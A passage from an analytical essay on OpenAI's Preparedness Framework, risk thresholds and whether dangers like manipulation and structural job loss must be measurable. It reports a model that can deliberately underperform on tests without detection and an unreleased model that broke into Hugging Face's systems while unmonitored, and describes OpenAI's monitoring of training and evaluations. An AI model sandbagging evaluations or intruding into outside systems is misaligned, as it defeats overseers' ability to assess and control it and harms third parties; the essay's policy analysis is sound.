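There is a good case for keeping the criterion anyway. Crossing a threshold can force a company to stop work on a very expensive model. If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it, the company will be tempted to decide that it hasn't. OpenAI's earlier framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes its removal, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. Manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework has a similar problem. OpenAI lists the danger because the law requires it, but sets no risk tiers for it and argues that monitoring models after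 release may work better than testing them beforehand.

Withholding a model is also a poor remedy for a structural risk. A company that refused to release a model because it might put people out of work would mostly help its competitors. Taxes, property law and rules about which decisions humans must make are more likely to work, and governments control those.

A danger can become more measurable after a company adds it to its list of risks. Google added manipulation to its list while the research was at an early stage, and developed tests for it. If every company had waited for good tests before adding manipulation, fewer people would have had a reason to create them.

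Even the dangers that OpenAI considers measurable are hard to measure. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 more recent flaws. When researchers push Astra to underperform deliberately, it can also do so without being detected, which could make future test results less trustworthy. Earlier in the summer, during a test, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring that model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

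These problems are a reason to be modest about test results, but they don't make an unmeasurable threshold more useful. The best compromise is probably to require measurability only for thresholds that stop a release, not for deciding which dangers deserve research. Governments could then watch for structural risks by measuring society directly, for example by checking whether public spending still responds to what voters want.

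OpenAI's rules are due to change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, the company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current Preparedness Framework. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. This may catch a model doing something nobody had thought to test for. But the changes OpenAI describes all concern how it trains, secures and monitors its own models, and none of them would add a slow, society-wide danger to its list of risk categories.
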